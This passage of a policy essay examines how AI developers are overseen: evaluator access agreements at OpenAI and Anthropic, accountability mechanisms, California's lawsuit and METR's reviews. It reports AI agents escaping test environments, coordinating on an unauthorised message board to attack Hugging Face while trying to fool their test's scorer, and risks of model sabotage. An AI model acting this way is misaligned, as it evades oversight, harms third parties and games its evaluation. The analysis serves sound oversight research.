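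The Forum could easily close most of these gaps by asking about the previous four years and about current job talks, and by applying its rule on control to competitors as well. The donor ties would be harder to remove, because few people without an interest in AI have offered to pay for this work.

### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC reported that questions about evaluators' funding, access and reporting remained open.

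On 16 November OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi collected the terms from OpenAI and the assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor its models.
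- Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct their training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

This is far more than outsiders had before. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The assessors can also see models that the public can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this should help them find failures the company had not anticipated.

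But OpenAI decided much of what the four assessors would look for. It acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face breach. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. An assessor could therefore report accurately on every question in its agreement without examining the decisions that preceded the breach.

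Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The table compares these terms with Apollo's at OpenAI and the Forum's conditions.

| | The Forum's minimum | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess similar risks | Selected models, training data and records | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams |
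| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Free conversation only with staff OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Redaction | A time-limited process, only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Only narrow categories, such as customer data and model design |
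| Publication | Evaluators have full editorial control | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them |

The limits on staff interviews may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't warn the assessors about a manager without the company knowing. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

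Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It may also explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. These protections are valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. But Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, thought it could safely give outsiders more freedom, as its terms show.

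Not all of Anthropic's outside evaluators have that freedom. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluation, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

### Small edits and missing evidence

Developers have reviewed evaluators' reports before publication for some time. In one case, METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI had asked it to remove a passage from its review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The passage compared the published version of an OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison and said its conclusions had not changed.

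The edit was small, and METR told readers about it, but they can no longer check the passage, which was evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A company with this power can affect how convincing an evaluator's conclusions are without changing the conclusions themselves.

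Nobody has shown that AI evaluators report differently depending on who pays them. The cases above concern access and evidence, and there are too few evaluations to compare paid with unpaid ones fairly. The studies of auditors, rating agencies and garages give good reason to expect some effect where developers choose and pay the evaluator and nobody repeats the evaluation. They are a much weaker guide to the size of that effect among AI researchers, many of whom took the job because they worry about the technology.

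### Pooled money, random assignment and cooling-off periods

Pooled funding would stop a developer from rewarding a favourable report with a larger fee. Several developers, or the government, would pay into a fund, and its managers would pay the evaluators. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could withdraw after a critical report, so a compulsory levy would protect evaluators better. Evaluators would have a reason to please the fund's managers, so the managers would also need to be independent of the developers.

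Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI evaluators than for auditors of textile plants. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have different skills, and a random draw might send a specialist in one kind of risk to investigate another. A fund could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each task, once there are enough of them. Duflo and her colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator surely does.

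Cooling-off periods limit movement between reviewers and companies. California bars auditors from assigning someone to check work that person was responsible for at the company within the past year. A rule could also bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after they assess it. The patent study suggests that this would reduce leniency, but the study of securities lawyers suggests that it might also remove a reason to be tough. It might also lead good candidates to turn down evaluator jobs. A lighter rule would require evaluators to disclose job talks immediately and leave the assessment until the talks end.

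| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer paying more for a kinder report | The developer can still refuse access |
| Random assignment | A developer choosing a lenient evaluator | The evaluator may want a job at the developer |
| Cooling-off period | A quick move between evaluator and developer | The evaluator may want to be invited back |

An evaluator can depend on a developer even when no money changes hands. Suppose access to a company's unreleased models is worth $3 million a year to a nonprofit, because of the research it makes possible and the donations this research attracts. If a harsh report would lower the chance that the company renews the access from 90% to 70%, the report costs the nonprofit $600,000 on average. Paying the nonprofit's salaries from a pool would not change that figure.

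Evaluators depend less on developers for access when anyone can use the model. METR assessed two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, where outsiders need permission to investigate. Granting access for a long fixed term would help because the developer could not end it soon after a bad report, though the evaluator would still worry about renewal as the term ran out. Lawmakers could remove more of the pressure by requiring developers to admit evaluators and having someone else decide which ones return.

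## What can correct or remove a reviewer when no market does

Pooled fees and random assignment would make reviewers less dependent on developers, but independent reviewers can still be wrong. Someone else then has to notice the mistake and have the power to act on it.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

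The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. Bovens notes that the publicity alone ruined her reputation and career.

An AI institute that publishes its test results is open, but on this definition it is accountable only if somebody in particular can demand an explanation. Zico Kolter would not tell a journalist whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release, but he discussed its delays when he testified in court.

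### When people cannot take their custom elsewhere

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A shopkeeper whose customers leave can see from the sales figures that something is wrong, even if nobody says what it is.

The public cannot switch to a different AI safety agency. A hospital hit by an AI agent's cyberattack had no chance to choose a stricter reviewer for the model. Its managers can only complain, which takes time and requires knowing whom to complain to. Developers can complain to officials too, but they can also stop hiring an outside evaluator they find too strict.

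Hirschman warned that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining). When Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly, those who cared most about service switched to lorries. With its most demanding critics gone and public money covering the lost revenue, the railway's managers had little reason to improve. Resignations by AI safety staff can have a similar effect. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage could criticise OpenAI more freely after they left, but they could no longer object to its decisions in internal meetings.

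### Looking for mistakes or waiting for complaints

Legislators can search for an agency's mistakes themselves or wait for people to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, legislators and their staff inspect a sample of the agency's work. They set up fire alarms by giving citizens and interest groups the right to see decisions, object to them and appeal.

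McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress had good reason to prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over routinely inspecting agencies ("police patrols"). Inspections use up time on decisions that nobody objects to, and a legislator gets more credit for helping an angry voter than for finding a fault nobody had noticed. A Congress that rarely inspects agencies might therefore still be overseeing them.

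Later studies support parts of this. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often because a group is unhappy with a decision. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. But an alarm has no effect until a legislator decides to intervene, and Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that researchers knew far less about how legislators make that decision than about the formal procedures.

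Suppose an AI agency makes 100 decisions, of which ten are bad, and the victims recognise two of the bad ones. Complaints would reveal those two with little effort. Inspectors who could recognise a bad decision would have to examine 20 random decisions to find two bad ones on average. But they would also learn that about a tenth of the decisions were bad, and they might find kinds of mistake that no victim notices.

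AI safety probably needs more routine inspections than most subjects. Hugging Face, a technology company with skilled staff, noticed the attack on its systems, but a small clinic might never find out that an AI agent had copied its records.

### Who can act, and how quickly

The table sets out the main ways to correct or remove a reviewer. The speeds are rough, since they vary between countries and cases.

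| Mechanism | Who acts | What they go on | Usual speed | Consequence | Must someone prove fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A minister, president or chief executive | Reports from staff, or news of an accident | Days, or months if the law protects the post | The reviewer loses the job | Only if the law protects the post |
| Reappointment | Whoever made the appointment | The reviewer's record over a term | Every few years | The reviewer leaves at the end of the term | No |
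| Budget | Legislators, or a company's managers | Spending plans and past results | Every year | Fewer staff and tests | No |
| Legislative hearing | A committee | Testimony, documents and complaints | Weeks or months | Bad publicity, and perhaps a new law | No |
| Court review | A judge, if someone sues the agency | Evidence from both sides | Months or years | The agency must withdraw or reconsider its decision | Yes |
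| Inspector general or national auditor | The auditor | The agency's internal records | Months | A critical report, which others must act on | The auditor needs evidence |
| Central review of rules | An office close to the head of government | A draft rule and its expected effects | Weeks or months, before the rule applies | Officials must revise the draft | No |
| Sunset clause | Legislators | The record of the rule or agency | On a fixed date | The rule or agency ends unless they renew it | No |
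| Liability | A court, if a victim or government sues | Evidence from both sides | Often years | The company or auditor pays, or must change its conduct | Usually |
| Loss of licence | A licensing agency | Inspections and complaints | Months | The auditor can no longer do the work | Usually |

Dismissal is quick, but the person who can dismiss a reviewer may be a poor judge of the reviewer's work. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a dismissal was justified, as with the three safety researchers at OpenAI. Legal protection for a reviewer's post would make it harder to remove someone for being strict, but also for being careless.

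A budget cut affects careful and careless reviewers alike. Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power, and no one had to show that its work was bad. If an agency tests models carelessly, cutting its budget may make its tests worse, because staff will have less time for each one.

Hearings can give legislators information they would otherwise lack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In May 2024, a British House of Commons committee on science and technology said it was concerned by suggestions that the country's AI institute had been unable to test some models before release. It asked the government to name any developers that had refused access. The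 committee could embarrass the government and those developers, but it could not order anyone to hand over a model.

Inspectors general and national auditors can see an agency's files, including test results that are too dangerous to publish. They usually cannot enforce their recommendations, and neither can most ombudsmen, who investigate complaints from the public. Bovens explains that they depend on parliament to press a minister, who then presses the head of the agency. The official warnings about oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes show how this can fail. An audit office would also need AI specialists to judge whether a safety test was any good. Without them, it could check only whether the agency had followed its procedures.

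A central body can review a rule before it does any harm. In December 2020 the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the European Commission's estimates of what a new law will do, gave a negative opinion on the analysis behind the AI Act. The Commission revised the analysis and received a positive opinion in March 2021. But such review covers only the rules that officials propose, not the rules they should have written but didn't, or their decisions to clear particular models.

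Courts are better at correcting false refusals than false approvals. A developer that the Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. But someone harmed by a model that the AI Office failed to investigate may not know that the Office made a decision, and courts are generally reluctant to order an agency to start an investigation.

Victims can sue the developer. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging the company did not report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Governments are much harder to sue over their officials' judgements, so liability puts more pressure on companies and private auditors than on public agencies.

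Few sunset clauses or licence rules for AI reviewers have had time to work. Connecticut's scheme for approving private verifiers is a multi-year pilot, so legislators will have to decide whether to continue it. California's ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors doesn't start until 2029.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's response to the Hugging Face breach has gone further than any of these cases. A complaint led to an investigation and then a lawsuit.

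After Hugging Face reported the attack in July 2026, Pennsylvania and 14 other states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

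On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment.

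California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company could reasonably publish only the serious ones. Outsiders would need a description of each incident to tell whether OpenAI left out only minor incidents or also some of the worst.

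According to the complaint, the state subpoenaed OpenAI for such details and instead received public information, the company's blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they should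 not have, according to NPR.

No court has ruled on the allegations. They rest on two general California laws, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

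If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the penalties would total $5 billion. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it would bind the company in future.

The case could also give voluntary safety promises more legal force. If a court found that OpenAI had deceived the public by promising precautions it did not take, reviewers could warn managers that ignoring a public promise might be illegal even where SB 53 does not enforce it. Companies might respond by promising less. They might also disclose fewer incidents, since California based some of its allegations on OpenAI's disclosures.

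Bonta, California's attorney general, has his own interests. He agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for safety commitments, so a failure at OpenAI reflects on his earlier judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That gave the state a financial reason to be lenient, but it sued anyway. Bonta is also an elected official, so a popular lawsuit against an AI company may help him with voters.

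One victim's complaint was enough to start the investigation, but it could reveal only one incident. To learn about the others, the state had to ask OpenAI for its records, much as inspectors on patrol would, and the state says the company obstructed that effort. If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to produce evidence, although a judge could keep sensitive documents secret.

Other states are using the courts too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the suits allege the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. The law firms and officials behind such cases can act without waiting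 for Congress to pass an AI law.

### What market exit does without proof

A company that keeps losing money closes even if nobody works out what it did wrong, but a lawsuit or an investigation leads to consequences for a reviewer only if several people each succeed at their part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone notices a reviewer's bad decision, a 40% chance that a court or committee then takes it up, a 50% chance that it gets the evidence, and a 50% chance that it then imposes a consequence. Only 5% of bad decisions would have any consequence for the reviewer. If the court or committee could always get the evidence, the figure would double to 10%.

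Fixed terms and sunset clauses come closest to market exit, because the reviewer or rule goes unless somebody decides to keep it. Budgets can also shrink without proof of a mistake. Because these powers don't require such proof, they are easy to misuse. A developer that wanted to remove a strict official might fail to prove misconduct in court but still persuade a minister not to reappoint them.

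One compromise is to appoint the official for a single long, non-renewable term and allow dismissal only for proven misconduct. The official would eventually leave without anyone having to prove a mistake, and a minister could not threaten to withhold reappointment. However, the public would be stuck with a mediocre official for years, and the official might still make decisions with a later job in mind.

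Unlike market exit, a court or committee can consider harm to strangers. It can also ask why a reviewer made a decision and correct that decision without closing the organisation.

### An auditor for the auditors

Courts and legislators are unlikely to examine many AI audits closely. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a specialised nonprofit to oversee private auditors of frontier AI. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit publicly traded companies.

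The new body would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. It could withdraw accreditation, fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. It might ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first. The government would have the final say on the body's standards. The body could pay more than government agencies do, which would help it compete with AI companies for experts.

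Setting it up would require new laws, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers first pay for regular public reports on audit quality. The reports might embarrass careless auditors, but companies could still hire them, and an AI company that paid for the reports would have an interest in their conclusions.

The proposal raises the question of who would review the overseer. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB, appointing its members and approving its rules. The Commission answers to the president and Congress, who answer to voters. Few voters have an opinion about audit inspections, so in practice the people at the top of this chain rarely look at the PCAOB's work.

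The PCAOB has itself had serious failures. Some of its employees leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, so the firm could prepare. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG or wanted a job there. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included its use of this information. Staff at an AI overseer could face the same temptation, since auditors and developers would both want their skills.

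Extra layers of review can help even if none is perfect. Suppose auditors miss 20 serious faults a year, and an overseer that rechecks all their work finds ten of them. If a further reviewer found half of the rest, five would remain. But if each layer cost $10 million a year, the overseer would spend $1 million per fault found and the further reviewer $2 million. The extra layers would also find far fewer faults if everyone used the same flawed test, because they would tend to miss the same ones.

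Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members, to stop any one country from capturing the overseer. How well this worked would depend on how many governments had to agree to a removal. If it took four out of five, any two could protect a bad board member. If one government could act alone, it might remove a good member for being too strict with its own companies.

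## How a reviewer's judgement can be scored when disasters are rare

An overseer that inspects AI auditors needs to know which of them judge well, as does a minister deciding whether to reappoint an official. If disasters are rare, good and bad reviewers alike will usually have clean records, so checking whether disasters follow a reviewer's approvals does little to tell them apart.

### What thirty approvals without a disaster prove

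Suppose every release independently has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that *n* releases all avoid disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 releases, this chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%. So after 30 approvals without a disaster, a statistician using the usual 95% confidence level can rule out only risks above about 10% per release.

Suppose one reviewer put the risk of disaster at 1% per release and another put it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both reviewers would expect to see no disasters.

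| Approvals without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk per release | Chance of this record if the risk is 1% | Chance of this record if the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |

After 30 clean releases, someone who initially thought the two reviewers equally likely to be right would give the second reviewer only a 57% chance of being the better judge. The odds in that reviewer's favour would reach 20 to 1 after about 330 clean releases, which would take 33 years at ten releases a year.

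In practice the problem is probably worse, because AI releases are neither comparable nor independent. A new model can usually do more than the last one, so the safety of 30 weaker models is limited evidence about the next. Models from one company also share safeguards, which can fail for all of them at once, so 30 releases that depend on the same faulty filter are closer to one trial than to 30. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

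### Judging the method or the result

When disasters are too rare for results to show much about a reviewer's judgement, an overseer could instead assess how the reviewer reaches decisions. Psychologists call this "process accountability" and distinguish it from "outcome accountability", which depends on whether the decision turned out well.

In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience. It also helps if they don't know the audience's view, and if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their conclusion. People who know the audience's view tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed to an opinion tend to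 look for arguments that they were right.

An internal safety reviewer often knows that managers want to launch, and may have to explain an approval only after something has gone wrong. Under these conditions, it is sensible for the reviewer to keep a file that would look good to an investigator. The reviewer might run a test that reveals nothing about the model because leaving it out would be hard to defend, and avoid writing down doubts that somebody could quote later. Asking for written reasons before the reviewer knows what managers think would improve the decision more.

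Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether process or outcome accountability works better. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people who expected to explain their method made better-calibrated probability judgements. (A person is well calibrated if, for example, events they rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Accountability for results alone did not improve calibration and could make judgements noisier.

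Welton Chang and colleagues found the opposite in 2017, when they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time, but the method group shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the method group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

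The tournament lasted long enough for forecasters to see many results and learn from them, which may explain the difference. A reviewer who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe gets no such feedback. Overseers would therefore do better to judge that estimate by its reasoning, and to hold reviewers accountable for outcomes only when events will soon confirm or refute their predictions.

### Scoring predictions of nearer events

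The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the chance they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *f*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *q*. Someone who believes 80% can expect to score 0.16 if they say so, and 0.1825 if they say 95% to sound confident.

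Luck can hide a difference that small, so an overseer would need more than 100 independent forecasts of this kind to be fairly sure which forecaster was better. The score is almost useless for disasters themselves. If the true risk is 1%, a reviewer who forecasts 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who forecasts 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998.

It would be better to ask an AI reviewer to predict whether outside testers will get past a model's cyber safeguards within 30 days of its release, or whether an agent will leave its test environment in the next three months. These events are common enough to give a useful score within a year or two. But a reviewer who predicts them well might still be poor at judging catastrophes, which may happen in ways that no earlier incident did.

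Some published ratings are unsuitable for this kind of scoring. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that an assessor who gets too little information must either give a best guess or assume the worst. A best guess lets a company hide bad news, while assuming the worst encourages disclosure but makes the rating a poor forecast. The ratings project AI Lab Watch initially marked Google down on security because it disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

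### Checks that do not need a disaster

An overseer can also test reviewers directly by having a random sample of their work repeated, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. These back-checks work best where there is something definite to repeat, such as an attack that got past a safeguard.

An overseer that plants faults in the files it sends to a reviewer knows what the reviewer should find. Suppose it plants 20 serious faults and the reviewer finds 16. The best estimate is that the reviewer finds 80% of such faults, although with only 20 faults the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The overseer should also include files without faults, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find all 20.

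When there is no known answer, the overseer can give two reviewers the same files and see how often they agree. They will often agree by chance. If each clears 90% of files at random, they will both clear 81% and both refuse 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Statisticians therefore measure agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If the reviewers agree on 90% of files, the figure is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 44%.

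Near misses are events that could have become disasters but did not. Suppose they are 20 times as common as disasters. If the risk of disaster is 1% per release, a fifth of releases should have a near miss, and the chance of seeing none in 30 releases is about 0.1%. If the risk is 0.1%, that chance is 55%. Thirty releases could therefore be enough to distinguish between the two reviewers in the earlier example, provided the ratio of 20 to 1 is roughly correct and someone records the near misses.

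Reviewers could cheat on every one of these measures.

| Measure | How a reviewer could game it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Choose questions with obvious answers, or predict few incidents and then avoid looking for them | Someone else sets the questions and decides the answers |
| Back-checks | Take care only over work that looks likely to be repeated, or collude with the checker | Choose the sample at random afterwards and change the checkers |
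| Planted faults | Learn what planted faults look like and search only for those | Invent new kinds of fault and keep them secret |
| Agreement | Copy a colleague, or give the verdict that most reviewers would give | Reviewers record their verdicts before they talk |
| Near misses | Call serious incidents minor, or fail to report them | Outsiders inspect the original logs |

Agreement between two reviewers proves little if both trust the same bad test. Counting near misses can penalize the company that looks hardest for them. California says in its suit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but a developer with worse monitoring might have found only ten such cases.

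### What METR's reviews of Anthropic changed

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. Two covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Another covered the risk of a model automating research and development. METR sorted its objections into minor issues, significant ones that added real uncertainty, and critical ones that would change the report's main conclusion.

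| METR's review | Subject | What happened to METR's objections | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 significant and 1 minor removed, in expectation of Anthropic's changes | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |

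The reviews improved the reports. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic added details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 after METR recommended it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic argued in a draft that dangerous goals would mostly come from reinforcement learning. METR replied that they might also come from earlier stages of training, and dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the text.

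However, these are changes to documents. METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's safeguards, such as monitoring nearly all use of its coding tool instead of 10%, but METR's list of what Anthropic revised includes no safeguard changes. The 2026 reviews also came too late to affect the launch of Opus 4.6, which the public was already using.

The most important evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave answers suggesting it could, or might. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

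METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also counted one of the five employees as a no, although that person had never directly said that the model fell short.

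METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. METR found the mistake after Anthropic gave it more information about the follow-up conversations. Outsiders can rarely see an AI reviewer make an error and then correct it, and they can here only because METR examined the same survey twice. An overseer could create more such cases by putting a known mistake into a draft before a reviewer reads it.

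METR partly relied on the absence of incidents. In March it said it was more confident in its judgement about sabotage because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities. In May it relied on months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The second argument is stronger than the first. If Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job, some of its many users would probably have shown this within months. But a model that sabotaged work only rarely, or hid the sabotage, might cause no public incident for years. A few weeks without reports of either are therefore much weaker evidence about sabotage than about what the model can do.

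METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been too generous, and the lack of a catastrophe cannot show which. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of the 2026 reviews, although it did not use it. As long as developers have this power, a score based on published reviews may leave out the harshest ones. METR wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information.

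METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic later found a serious gap in its filters for these weapons. Anthropic then revised an earlier risk rating for known types of them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It would be unfair to mark a reviewer down for a section nobody asked it to check, but a reader who saw that METR had agreed with "the report" might have thought METR had checked all of it.

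### Six days inside OpenAI

After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate what its agents had done. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test.

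The extra visits made the findings more reliable. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the message board. To check how complete this new set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

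METR had already described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder. The August investigation fell short of that in several ways.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of which lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
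| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
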